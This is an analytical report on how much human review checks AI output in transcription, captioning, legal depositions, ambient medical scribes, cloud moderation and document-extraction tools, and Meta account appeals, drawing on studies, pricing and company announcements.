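OpenAI's Whisper soon improved. In December 2023, it invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings on which it had previously done so. Koenecke and colleagues ran the same recordings through rival systems, including Rev's, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected recordings on which Whisper failed, so the test was poorly suited to finding its rivals' failures.

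Later work found the problem in other companies' systems. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared transcripts from seven systems, three of them from Nvidia, with recordings of corporate earnings calls. Every system invented text, at rates ranging from 21% to 44% of the clips. A typical user would see much lower rates, because the researchers chose clips on which the systems disagreed. Many inventions were harmless phrases such as "thank you", but a language model rated more than a quarter of most systems' inventions as severely changing the meaning. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested three newer systems from other developers on clips of noise without speech, and the systems produced text for 25% to 29% of the clips.

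*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that Whisper remains popular, with about 4.6 million downloads of large-v3 a month. The model wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of silence. Further training reduced this to one, but the retrained model still wrote words for almost half of the real recordings without speech. Training a model to invent less text can also make it miss things people did say. A version that another group trained on non-speech audio invented much less, but it recovered only 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the model it was based on.

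Software also has trouble identifying which passages a person should check. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) found that Whisper's confidence measures were "highly ineffective" at detecting invented text, so a seller that relied on a confidence threshold would let many inventions through. The paper's best detector that worked without a correct transcript examined the model's internal calculations. It found about two-thirds of the inventions in the difficult earnings-call clips, and at least three in ten of its warnings were false.

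### Captions for viewers who cannot hear

Deaf viewers cannot check captions against the audio, the way a journalist can replay an interview to check a doubtful quotation. They also usually have no say in whether the video's owner pays for a person to correct the captions.

Rev says its AI captions are about 90% accurate, lower than the 95% it advertises for AI transcripts. Unlike Rev's human captions, the AI captions also leave out speaker names and sound effects, so even if every word is correct, a viewer might not know who is talking or that an alarm is ringing. Rev says its AI captions meet the requirements of the Americans with Disabilities Act for only some videos.

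3Play Media has tested how much these omissions matter. In its 2023 results, reported by Business Wire, the best systems were 93% accurate on words alone but 82% accurate when punctuation, sound effects and other formatting were included. 3Play Media's *The 2025 State of ASR* (2025) describes a later test on 205 hours of video. Pearson (2025) announced that every system still fell short of accessibility requirements and that accuracy on recorded English was levelling off. 3Play Media sells human correction, so it benefits from both conclusions.

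Caption errors can also hurt the speaker. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in automatic subtitles lowered people's ratings of the speaker and the content. A guest lecturer with a strong accent may therefore make a worse impression if the host chooses the cheaper captions.

Lawsuits have shifted some of this third-party loss back to the organisations that publish videos. In 2015 the National Association of the Deaf sued Harvard and MIT, alleging that many of their online videos had no captions or inaccurate ones. Harvard settled in 2019 and MIT in 2020, and both agreed to provide captions that meet industry standards. Universities under such agreements can still start from automatic captions, but they have a stronger reason to pay someone to correct them. Enforcement will probably work best against missing or garbled captions, because deaf viewers have little reason to question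 an incorrect caption that reads fluently.

### Why legal transcripts still need a signature

Rev sells legal transcripts by the page. For a 200-page deposition (a witness's sworn testimony outside court), the prices are:

| Version | Price for 200 pages | Accuracy, according to Rev | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rough draft | $70 | Not stated | – |
| Human rough draft | $450 | 99% | 100 |
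| Ready to Certify | $500 | 99.7% | 30 |
| Ready to Certify Premium | $650 | 99.97% | 3 |

Even the "Ready to Certify" versions need a final review and a signature. In US federal civil cases, Rule 30(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the officer who took the deposition to certify in writing that the transcript accurately records the testimony. The certificate is an attestation, a recorded statement by a named person who takes responsibility for the text. Judges and opposing lawyers rely on a transcript they did not order, and one missing "not" can reverse a witness's answer. If the parties dispute the wording, the court can question the person who signed, which it cannot do with software.

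Readers can't tell from a signature how carefully the signer checked the text. Rev's "Ready to Certify" transcript costs only 25 cents more a page than its human rough draft, while having a second transcriptionist review an ordinary transcript costs $1.75 a minute. The extra 25 cents is unlikely to pay for someone to listen to the whole recording again, so the person who signs must either listen to it or trust Rev's work.

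## Medical notes after vendors offered versions without a human checker

Doctors also sign documents that other people rely on. A patient's next doctor uses the last doctor's note to learn which drugs the patient takes and what the plan was, and insurers use it to decide what to pay. Many doctors have dictated these notes. Speech recognition software turned the dictation into a draft, a medical transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor read and signed it.

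Ambient scribes are software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. Since 2023, vendors have sold versions without a paid specialist to review the draft, so the doctor is the only person who checks it. These vendors usually charge a monthly subscription for each doctor, while general transcription services charge by the minute.

### Transcriptionists removed most of the errors

Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, counted the errors at each stage of the older workflow. They compared each version of 217 notes, which 144 doctors dictated at two American health systems in 2016, with a careful transcript of the recording. Two physicians then judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning the error could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's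 care.

| Stage | Errors | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software draft | 8,161 | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor's signature | 328 | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists cut the number of errors by 94%, and the doctors cut the remaining errors by 29%. The doctors did better on clinically significant errors, removing about half of the 41 that reached them. Even so, the transcriptionists removed 427 of the 447 clinically significant errors that the two groups caught.

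A doctor working alone would have had to catch 96% of the errors in the software's draft to match the old result. It is hard to tell from this study how close doctors would have come, because they were reading notes that were already nearly clean and knew a professional had corrected them. They removed 59% of the errors left in office notes but less than a fifth of those left in discharge summaries and operative notes.

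*For the record*, a review of ambient voice technology in healthcare, credits human review with reducing the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But about 88% of that drop came before the doctor saw the note, so the figure only weakly supports a workflow in which the doctor is the only reviewer.

Dictation was also easier for the software, because a dictating doctor has already decided what belongs in the note and the software only has to get the words right. An ambient scribe must choose what to keep from a conversation and work out who said it. The 2016 error rates are therefore weak evidence of how accurate today's scribes are, but they show how much the transcriptionist was correcting.

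### Nuance sold both versions

Nuance, a speech recognition company owned by Microsoft, made the software that the two health systems used. Its ambient scribe, DAX, originally included a stage of human review. Nuance's *Dragon Ambient eXperience* (2023) shows a quality review between the AI's draft and the doctor's signature.

In 2023 Nuance announced DAX Express, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 and had no human reviewer. Healthcare Dive reported that doctors would get their notes in seconds, whereas human review had delayed them by a few hours. Fewer than 100 doctors were trying it at the time. *Nuance doubles down on Microsoft-backed AI tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that by September Nuance had put it on general sale as DAX Copilot.

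Nuance kept selling the human-reviewed version as DAX Full-Service. Its *Solution comparison* (2024) lists a delivery time of four hours or more and recommends the service for doctors who don't mind waiting and have "highly specific documentation needs". A specialist edits the draft and copies it into the patient's record. With DAX Copilot, the doctor edits the note and also copies it into the record, unless the clinic uses the version built into the Epic record system. A doctor who switched to Copilot therefore took over some clerical work as well as the checking.

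In March 2025 Microsoft launched Dragon Copilot, which, according to Imaging Technology News (2025), combines DAX's ambient listening with Nuance's dictation software. It is unclear whether the human-reviewed service continued after the launch.

While both versions were available, Nuance's *Train your DAX Copilot* (2023) gave doctors a short guide to choosing between them. It asks whether the doctor needs the note soon, wants information pasted in from the record, is seeing a patient who isn't on the schedule, or has formatting requests. None of the questions is about how likely an error is or how much harm it could do. A doctor who followed the guide would send a routine note with unusual formatting to a human reviewer and use the automatic version for an unscheduled patient with a complicated history. If optional review is meant to direct human attention to the cases where it matters most,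 this guide would not have done that.

Fast delivery may improve accuracy in one way, though, because a doctor who gets the draft within seconds can check it while the conversation is fresh. In the older workflow that Zhou and colleagues studied, half of the notes were still unsigned 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned them. To find out whether fresher memory makes up for losing the specialist, researchers would need to compare signed notes from both versions with the recordings.

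### Augmedix's customers moved to review on request

Augmedix, a San Francisco company, began selling remote documentation services in 2014. By spring 2024 it had three main products, which differed in how much of the work a human specialist did. The revenue figures come from the company's May 13 earnings call (Augmedix, 2024).

| Product | What the specialist does | Average revenue per doctor per month |
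|---|---|---|
| Live | Works on the note during the visit and helps with orders, referrals and billing codes | About $2,400 |
| Go Assist | Checks and edits the AI's draft if the doctor wants it | $300–$600 |
| Go | Nothing | $300–$600 |

Chief executive Manny Krakaris gave a single price range for the two cheaper products, so the price of the optional check is not public. If both products' average prices fall within that range, the check adds at most $300 a month.

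On the same call, the company cut its 2024 revenue forecast from $60–62 million to $52–55 million. Chief financial officer Paul Ginocchio attributed about 80% of the cut, or $6 million, to lower bookings for Live and to customers moving from Live to Go Assist. The other 20% came from customers of an older product, Notes, who were also expected to move to Go Assist sooner than planned.

If the $6 million loss occurred in the second half of the year, it corresponds to roughly 400 to 550 doctors who switched to Go Assist or never signed up for Live. Augmedix's *Form 10-Q* (2024), its quarterly report to investors, lists 1,862 clinicians using its established services, so the shift was large for a company of this size.

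These customers moved from a product in which a person worked on every note to one in which a person checked a note only on request. Their review rate would depend on how often they asked for a check, which Augmedix did not report. A doctor who never asks for one gets the same notes from Go Assist as from Go. Go Assist has a fixed subscription fee, so doctors apparently pay nothing extra for each check, though they have to wait for it.

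The extra $2,000 or so a month for the version with a human covered more than checking. A Live specialist could resolve an ambiguity during the visit, which someone correcting a draft afterwards cannot do, and also handled other paperwork for the doctor. Some customers may have decided they could do without those services, whatever they thought of the AI's accuracy.

Better software made the switch possible, but customers had little time to find out how good it was, because Go Assist had only gone on sale in April. Krakaris counted 42 companies selling AI documentation and said that health systems were holding off on larger purchases while they ran trials. He also said that customers were already frustrated with products that relied on AI alone, although he had an obvious interest in saying so. But Augmedix had a financial reason to favor Go and Go Assist over Live, because specialists were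 its main cost and it expected higher profit margins on those two products. Commure, a healthcare software company, later bought Augmedix, whose public filings stop too early to show what mix of products customers settled on.

#### The doctor's time

Removing the specialist leaves more work for the doctor. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At 20 visits a day and 20 working days a month, that comes to 30 hours a month. If a specialist's check cost $300 a month and the doctor's time were worth $150 an hour, the check would pay for itself by saving the doctor two of those hours, even if it prevented no errors.

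Health systems may still decline to buy human review, because they pay for the subscription, while the doctor may edit the notes in the evening without extra pay.

Comparisons with human scribes also suggest that AI scribes shift work to the doctor. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study by Morey and colleagues of 710 emergency visits. Notes for adults were similar in quality whether the scribe was an AI or a human, but notes for children were worse with the AI. Doctors using the AI wrote more of the note themselves and spent longer in the notes section of the record.

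### What doctors change in the drafts

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a pilot at the University of California, Davis. During July and August 2024, 31 doctors who had volunteered for the pilot used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor was able to supply the amount of editing for 960 of them:

- The median note had 9.0% of its words changed.
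- Doctors left 14.9% of the notes completely unedited.
- The average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Some of this variation reflects the doctors' specialties. The median was about 8% in family practice and 34% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine), although the second figure comes from only 21 notes.

Most edits to AI-drafted notes concern medical content. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and changes of style in 7.2%. In one example, a draft gave the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician corrected it to 500 mg. The researchers selected only notes that clinicians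 had edited, so these percentages don't measure how often clinicians review drafts.

An edit to medical content does not always correct an error. The same group interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen mentioned fixing inaccuracies, while 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements and 26 mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read. Several softened a diagnosis that the AI had presented as certain, partly to protect themselves if the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

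Doctors have reasons to edit their notes that a manager buying an unchecked translation may lack. A vague note can cost the clinic an insurance payment, and a wrong one can be used against the doctor in court. These incentives are strongest for details that insurers and lawyers look for, and weaker for errors such as the wrong start date for a symptom, which may matter only to the patient and the next doctor.

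### A note without edits may be correct or unread

The 14.9% of notes that doctors at Davis left unedited could all have been fine as drafted. The doctors also rated 356 drafts for the study and found nothing wrong with 68% of them, a much larger share than they left unedited. The doctors may therefore have reviewed the unedited notes properly and found nothing to change.

A doctor who signs a draft without reading it leaves the same record as one who reads it and changes nothing. In the rated sample, 5.3% of drafts contained an error that the doctor considered a serious risk to the patient if left uncorrected. If doctors had left notes unedited at random, about 60 of the 7,545 notes in the pilot would have gone into patients' records with such an error. If they had left only sound drafts unedited, none would have, and the editing figures are consistent with either case.

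Edited notes are ambiguous too, because a doctor may rewrite the treatment plan for billing purposes and never look at the list of medications. So the review rate for ambient scribes could be higher or lower than 85%, the share of notes that doctors edited.

A doctor's habits over many notes are more informative than a single note. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) groups 207 clinicians by how they changed the wording of AI drafts. Most were moderate editors, 13.5% were heavy editors, and four clinicians (1.9%) accepted their drafts with almost no changes. Specialty did not explain the differences. Those four are unlikely to have received consistently better drafts than their colleagues, so they may have been less careful or less particular about wording.

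Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals track how many notes doctors leave unedited, as an early warning that doctors are becoming less careful. But that number would also rise if the software improved. To tell the two apart, a hospital could have someone compare a random sample of drafts and signed notes with the recordings. If the drafts contain fewer errors than before, less editing is reasonable. If the drafts are no better and more errors remain in the signed notes, the doctors are checking less.

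### Why omissions are hard to spot

The most common problem was missing information, which the Davis doctors reported in 18% of the drafts they rated. They reported invented information in 11.5%, and in 9.3% they reported that the AI had wrongly included real information from the visit or attributed it to the wrong person. The serious errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan, and the omission of a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

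Altogether, 32% of the drafts had at least one problem. That falls between the 2016 rates of clinically significant errors in dictated drafts, which were 63.6% before a transcriptionist's check and 14.7% after it. The comparison only hints that software has improved a great deal but has not fully replaced the transcriptionist, because the studies measured different things. Some of the problems at Davis were trivial, such as an irrelevant remark about a patient's ability to use a computer. On the other hand, the Davis doctors worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, while Zhou and colleagues had a transcript to compare with. The doctors therefore probably missed some errors, especially omissions.

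Omissions are harder for a doctor to notice than invented sentences, which are at least on the page. Cardiologists writing in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* found that their Dutch-language scribe had changed the stomach drug pantoprazole to "plantenzorg", which means plant care. Any doctor who reads that line will notice the error. To notice an omission, the doctor has to remember what is missing, without any reminder in a fluent, well-organised note. *For the record* makes the same point about the simulation studies it reviews.

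Even two reviewers can miss an omission. In one note that Zhou and colleagues examined, a doctor had prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The signed note read like an ordinary prescription for a dose every four hours.

Doctors restore a lot of missing material. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, they added about eight words to the AI's drafts for every word they deleted, though this ratio does not measure how much they forgot to add. Some of the added information was probably never said aloud, such as what the doctor saw during an examination. The clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed described adding "pertinent negatives", symptoms the patient had denied having. Without these, a later doctor may assume that nobody asked.

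A transcript of the visit would help clinicians check the note, and Nuance supplied one with DAX Copilot. But reading it for every patient would take up much of the time the scribe was supposed to save.

### Ontario approved scribes with little weight on accuracy

Ontario's government helps doctors buy ambient scribes from a list of approved vendors. Before approving them, the procurement agency Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings of medical visits, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, reports that each of the 20 approved vendors produced at least one kind of inaccuracy.

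| Problem | Approved systems, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed such details in both tests | 6 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information or suggested treatment that nobody had mentioned | 9 |

The first two rows imply that 23 of the 40 test notes, or 58%, lacked key details about mental health. The doctors at Davis reported omissions of any kind in only 18% of their drafts. The Ontario recordings may have been harder than an average visit. The Ontario evaluators also knew what the recordings contained, which makes omissions much easier to find.

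Two recordings are too few to estimate how often these systems fail in practice, and the vendors may have improved the systems since. The vendors also ran the tests themselves. They had to attest that they had not edited the notes they submitted, but nobody watched, so a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best note. The systems may therefore have performed worse in practice than in the tests.

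Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points in the scoring, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score. Vendors needed 371 points to pass, and those approved averaged 405, including 12 for accuracy. A vendor that matched this average in everything else could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed with 393.

The Auditor General recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security and bias in future, and setting minimum scores. Supply Ontario accepted the recommendation on minimum scores but rejected the one on weights, saying its weights were appropriate.

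#### Whether a sign-off would help

Low standards for the software would matter less if doctors reliably corrected the notes. OntarioMD, which advises the province's doctors on technology, had issued guidelines telling them to review each note. But the approved scribe software did not require doctors to attest that they had done so. The Auditor General recommended that vendors build this step into the software. Supply Ontario agreed to explore with vendors whether future contracts could require it.

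An attestation would make it harder for doctors to claim later that they didn't know a note needed checking. It might also prompt some doctors to read drafts they would otherwise have skipped, but it would not give them more time to read, and clicking a button takes only a second. In Zhou and colleagues' study, doctors had signed all 217 notes, and 17 still contained a clinically significant error.

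Doctors are responsible for the notes they sign. When a clinic chooses a scribe without a specialist's check, the clinic saves the fee, and the doctor takes on the work of checking the note and the legal risk. The patient may suffer the most from an error but usually has no say in which version the clinic buys. A patient can ask to read the note, and may be the only person besides the doctor who remembers the conversation well enough to notice what is missing.

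Regular spot checks would be better evidence of review than a sign-off. At Davis, doctors took a median of only 38 seconds to fill in the form rating a draft, but most rated fewer than the 20 notes they had agreed to, despite repeated reminders.

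## Cloud services that charged for human review item by item

A doctor has to sign every draft note, but a company that moderates uploaded photos or processes loan applications may handle millions of items a month, far more than its staff could look at. In April 2020 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, launched Amazon Augmented AI (A2I), a tool for sending some of those items to human reviewers.

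A2I worked with Amazon's automated services, including Rekognition, which flags images that may contain nudity or violence, and Textract, which reads scanned documents. Developers had to set up human review themselves. If they didn't, they received the machine's answers unchecked. According to AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI FAQs*, developers chose the type of task, provided instructions for the reviewers and defined the conditions that would trigger a check. They also chose whether the reviewers would be their own employees, a vendor from AWS's marketplace, or crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks.

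Amazon argued at the launch that many developers had wanted human review but found it too much trouble. Without a ready-made tool, they either spent more time managing reviewers than building their product or went without review (AWSInsider, 2020). A2I removed some of that work, but customers still had to judge how good the reviewers were. AWS required vendors to pass an annual data security audit, but its listed requirements include no standard for how many errors their staff should catch.

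### About six cents a page

The price list, AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI*, includes an example of a company that has crowd workers check 200,000 document pages in a month. Amazon charges $0.03 for each of the first 100,000 pages and $0.02 for each of the rest. The company also has three workers check every page and pays each of them $0.012:

(100,000 × $0.03) + (100,000 × $0.02) + (200,000 × 3 × $0.012) = $12,200

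That is about 6 cents a page. The reviewers receive $7,200 of the total and Amazon receives $5,000. A company that used its own employees would pay their wages and still owe Amazon the $5,000.

At 1.2 cents a page, a worker would have to check about 600 pages an hour, or one every six seconds, to earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Few people can compare a form with its scan that fast. AWS recommends using several reviewers per item. If three reviewers each caught 90% of errors independently, a majority vote would catch about 97%. The benefit is smaller when reviewers make the same mistakes, as they may when a smudged 7 looks like a 1.

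Some crowd workers may have used AI to do the checking, so customers who paid for human review could have received a second AI-generated answer instead. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland, who found that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI to complete their tasks. The share may have been lower for quick checks like these, where AI saves little time.

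The table compares the cost of this check with the cost of machine processing alone, using AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* and *Amazon Textract pricing*. All prices are for the lowest volumes, and the crowd workers' pay is the same as in Amazon's example.

| Item | Machine alone | Check by three crowd workers | Check as a multiple of the machine's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, moderated | $0.001 | $0.066 | 66 |
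| Page of plain text | $0.0015 | $0.066 | 44 |
| Page with a form | $0.05 | $0.066 | 1.3 |

Reviewing a form roughly doubles its cost, which a lender might accept for every application. Human review of an image costs so much more than automated moderation that it can cover only a small part of the total. A photo app would pay $1,000 to have Rekognition moderate a million images, and human review of just 2% of them would cost another $1,320. Trained moderators could have cost a different amount, because vendors on AWS's marketplace set their own prices.

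### Sending only the doubtful items to a person

Since customers could rarely afford to check everything, they had to choose what to check. The usual method relies on the confidence score, a number that expresses how certain the software is about its answer. It works as follows:

1. The software labels an item and gives the label a score.
2. If the score falls outside a range that the developer has defined as doubtful, the developer's program acts on the label immediately.
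3. If the score falls within that range, the item goes to a reviewer, who confirms or corrects the label.
4. The program acts on the reviewer's decision.

MSDN Magazine (2017) gives an example for Content Moderator, a Microsoft service similar to Rekognition. The developer publishes every image with a "racy" score below 0.7, blocks every image above 0.9 and sends the rest to a review team. Developers using A2I could set a separate range for each label. In an example from AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition*, the developer sends an image to a person if the software is between 90% and 99% confident that it contains a particular kind of nudity. At a score of 0.95, the first developer blocks the image automatically, while the second has a person look at it first.

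The developer also decides what happens to an item during and after the review, and can easily get this wrong. *Tutorial* (2021), a copy of Microsoft's instructions for moderating a Facebook page, includes sample code that deletes a post if a reviewer marks it as a violation. For pages that hide new posts by default, the code makes a post visible if the software does not send it for review. But it has no step for making a post visible after a reviewer approves it, so a customer who used the code unchanged could have paid people to approve posts that stayed hidden.

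#### What a threshold saves

This example again uses the first section's 100,000 pages, with errors on 5% of them and a catch rate of 90%. It also assumes that the least certain fifth of the pages contains 70% of the errors and that each check costs 6.6 cents, as in the table above.

| Pages reviewed | Cost | Errors caught | Errors reaching users | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | $1,320 | 900 | 4,100 | $1.47 |
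| The least certain fifth | $1,320 | 3,150 | 1,850 | $0.42 |
| All | $6,600 | 4,500 | 500 | $1.47 |

Choosing pages by confidence catches three and a half times as many errors for the same money. Reviewing the other 80,000 pages would catch another 1,350 errors at $3.91 per error, which is worth paying if an average error costs $10 but not if it costs $1.

The right cut-off therefore depends on how much harm an error would do. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers scored 95% are right 95% of the time, a company can use 100% minus an answer's score as its error rate and apply the earlier rule for when review is worth its price. With the same price and catch rate as before, it should review answers scored below about 93% if an error would cost $1, and below about 99% if it would cost $10. A bank might reasonably skip review of a phone number with a low score but check a loan amount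 with a high one. Google's review tool for Document AI, its document-reading service, let customers set the threshold for a single field to 100%, which sent every page containing that field to a reviewer, according to Google Cloud.

But customers may have used thresholds mainly to limit spending. Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* lists cost control among the benefits of these filters, along with reducing the financial risk of errors. A company that sets its threshold to fit a budget of 1,000 checks a month may leave many worthwhile checks undone. In content moderation, the platform pays for the checks, but much of the loss from errors falls on users whose harmless photos it blocks or who see something it should have blocked. Users can often appeal, but only after the mistake has been made.

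### Errors the software makes confidently

In the example, 1,850 errors remain after people review the least certain fifth of the pages. Reviewers missed 350 of them. The other 1,500 are on pages that no person saw because the software had given them high confidence scores, so better reviewers would not catch them. A rule based on a label's score also fails when the software misses a problem completely. For example, an image that contains nudity but gets a very low nudity score never enters the doubtful range that would send it to a reviewer.

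The company cannot count these errors from the reviewed pages, either. Reviewed pages have an error rate of 17.5%, compared with about 1.9% for unreviewed pages. A manager who sees only the review team's results cannot tell whether the rate for unreviewed pages is 0.1% or 5%.

A company can estimate the number of errors by having people review a random sample. *Introducing Amazon Augmented AI (A2I) for human reviews of machine learning predictions* (AWS, 2020) suggested sending random samples to reviewers to audit the software, and A2I let developers choose any share from 0.01% to 100%. In the example, checking 1,000 of the 80,000 confident pages would cost $66 and find about 19 errors. Allowing for chance, the company could estimate that all 80,000 contain roughly 800 to 2,200 errors. If reviewers miss a tenth of the errors in the sample, the estimate will be a tenth too low.

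A sample that is too small can be falsely reassuring. At A2I's lowest setting, reviewers would see 10 of the 100,000 pages. Even if 5% of all pages had errors, there would be a 60% chance that none of those 10 did.

#### Whether low confidence indicates an error

The 70% in the example is an assumption, and real systems may do much worse. Whisper's confidence measures, for example, were very poor at detecting invented text. In Nunziatini and Speroni's translation data, fuzzy matches held about a third of the errors. If the least certain fifth of the pages held only that share, review would leave 3,500 of the 5,000 errors in place instead of 1,850.

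Newer document software still produces confidence scores. Textract Insights, a version of Textract that uses generative AI, returns one for every value it extracts, according to AWS. LandingAI, which sells similar software, says a large bank sent its staff only the fields that needed attention, which cut their review time by 40–60%. The vendor's figure doesn't measure errors in the fields that skipped review, and a bank whose software was overconfident would save just as much time.

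Customers can test the scores on their own documents by having people check a random sample of answers, grouping the answers by score and counting the errors in each group. If answers scored above 95% are wrong one time in ten, no threshold will make the scores reliable. Customers need to repeat the test when the software or the documents change, because a new model may be more accurate overall while its scores are a worse guide to which answers are wrong.

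### Amazon, Google and Microsoft withdrew their tools

All three companies have closed their human review tools or stopped accepting new customers for them, but each went on selling the automated service that its tool was meant to check.

| Company | Human review tool | What happened to it | Automated service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Content Moderator's Review tool | Retired on December 31, 2021 | Due to retire on March 15, 2027, with a replacement already on sale |
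| Google | Document AI Human-in-the-Loop | Closed after January 16, 2025 | Still on sale |
| Amazon | A2I | Closed to new customers on July 30, 2026 | Rekognition and Textract still on sale |

Microsoft's Review tool was a website where a customer's moderators could look at flagged content. *What is Azure Content Moderator Service?* (Palani) reproduces Microsoft's announcement that the tool would retire at the end of 2021 and that automated moderation of text, images and video would not be affected. In February 2024, Microsoft marked Content Moderator itself for withdrawal. By the time it is withdrawn, the automated service will have run for more than five years without the Review tool. Microsoft directs customers to Azure AI Content Safety, which it promotes for its advanced AI features and better performance.

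Google announced a year in advance that it would end its human review tool for Document AI. The tool let customers have their own staff or a partner's staff correct the data that Document AI extracted. Google also sold the services of reviewers in India as a premium option, and was setting up a second team in Poland for customers who needed their data to stay in the European Union. Google Cloud now refers customers who want human review to three consulting partners, Devoteam, Searce and Quantiphi.

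Amazon's existing customers can continue to use A2I, but the company plans no new features, according to AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*. These customers have probably lost their cheapest group of reviewers, because the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*. The $12,200 example in the price list therefore presumably describes something nobody can buy any more. Amazon had closed Mechanical Turk and A2I to new customers on the same day, and promised that existing Mechanical Turk customers could stay. Within weeks, it announced the site's full closure and gave them 35 days' notice. A2I's remaining customers may want to plan for a similar closure.

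### Why the companies may have withdrawn them

None of the three companies gave a reason in its notice beyond Amazon's "careful consideration", and none published usage figures. At least four explanations are possible, and more than one may be right.

Amazon may have closed A2I to new customers because demand was weak. InfoQ (2025) described AWS's withdrawal of an earlier group of services in 2025 as a way to eliminate products with low adoption. But Amazon closed a wide range of products to new customers in the same round as A2I, so A2I's closure is weak evidence that customers had lost interest in human review specifically. IT Brief UK lists Amazon Kendra, Amazon Q Business and several machine learning tools, such as Model Monitor, among the other products closed.

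Some customers did use these tools. In *Document AI*, a thread on Google's customer forum, one said that an internal team checked documents whenever the software missed certain fields or extracted them with low confidence, and that this had "served us well". Another customer, GS_23, asked in *HITL alternative?* how to replace the tool without hiring one of Google's partners, writing "We want to built it ourselves."

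That suggests a second explanation, that companies with their own reviewers had little reason to pay for software to manage the reviews. In another example from Amazon's price list, a social media company's employees check 150,000 images a month, and Amazon charges $4,000. If each image takes five seconds and the employees earn $20 an hour, their wages come to about $4,200. The fee nearly doubles the cost of review, and the company pays $48,000 a year for a queue and a simple review screen. A company with a few developers could build those itself, and its employees would continue reviewing images after it stopped using A2I.

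Review may also have moved to specialist vendors. Google's referrals and LandingAI's product fit this explanation. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that AI companies now tend to use vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts. But those experts mostly help train and evaluate models, so growth in that business does not show that more people are checking invoices or photos before someone relies on the result.

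The fourth explanation is that the software improved until customers no longer needed a person. This cannot easily explain why Microsoft closed its Review tool almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, since the language models that might have replaced reviewers came later. It is more plausible for Google and Amazon. By 2024 Microsoft was testing a replacement for some human reviewers. Its *Auto Reviewer API Gated Preview Documentation* describes a service in which GPT-4 rechecks text that the moderation software has flagged, using written guidelines and examples supplied by the customer. Microsoft argued that relying purely on people "is not scalable" and causes delays.

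The documentation claims that language models have reached "human parity" at this task but gives no test results. A second check by a model may well catch many mistakes, and it costs little enough to apply to everything flagged. However, the service checks only text the first system flagged, so it can clear a harmless post but cannot find a harmful one that the first system let through.

Price may have mattered as much as accuracy. Textract Insights extracts up to 30 fields chosen by the customer for 4 cents a page, compared with 5 cents for the older forms feature, and returns simpler output for less than a cent. A2I's fee of 3 cents a page was once a modest addition to the cost of reading a form, but it is more than three times the price of the simpler output and excludes reviewers' pay.

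Amazon's billing records could help test some of these explanations. The company charged separately for each item its software processed and each item a person reviewed, so dividing the reviewed items by the processed items gives a customer's review rate within A2I. If heavy users gradually reviewed less as the software improved, better models would be a likely cause. If they suddenly stopped using A2I but kept using Textract, they probably moved their reviewers to another tool. Researchers could also compare companies that signed up for Rekognition or Textract just before the July 2026 closure with those that signed up just after. Both groups got the same software, but only the earlier group could add A2I. Amazon cannot see reviews outside its systems, so researchers would have to ask the companies how many items a person now checks.

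## Paying Meta to reach a person after an automated account ban

Facebook and Instagram users whose accounts are disabled by mistake may end up paying to reach a person. Meta, which owns both services, relies heavily on software to find and disable accounts that break its rules. Many users who appealed say that software rejected their appeals too. Some users have bought Meta Verified, a paid Meta subscription that includes access to support agents, hoping that an agent would restore their accounts.

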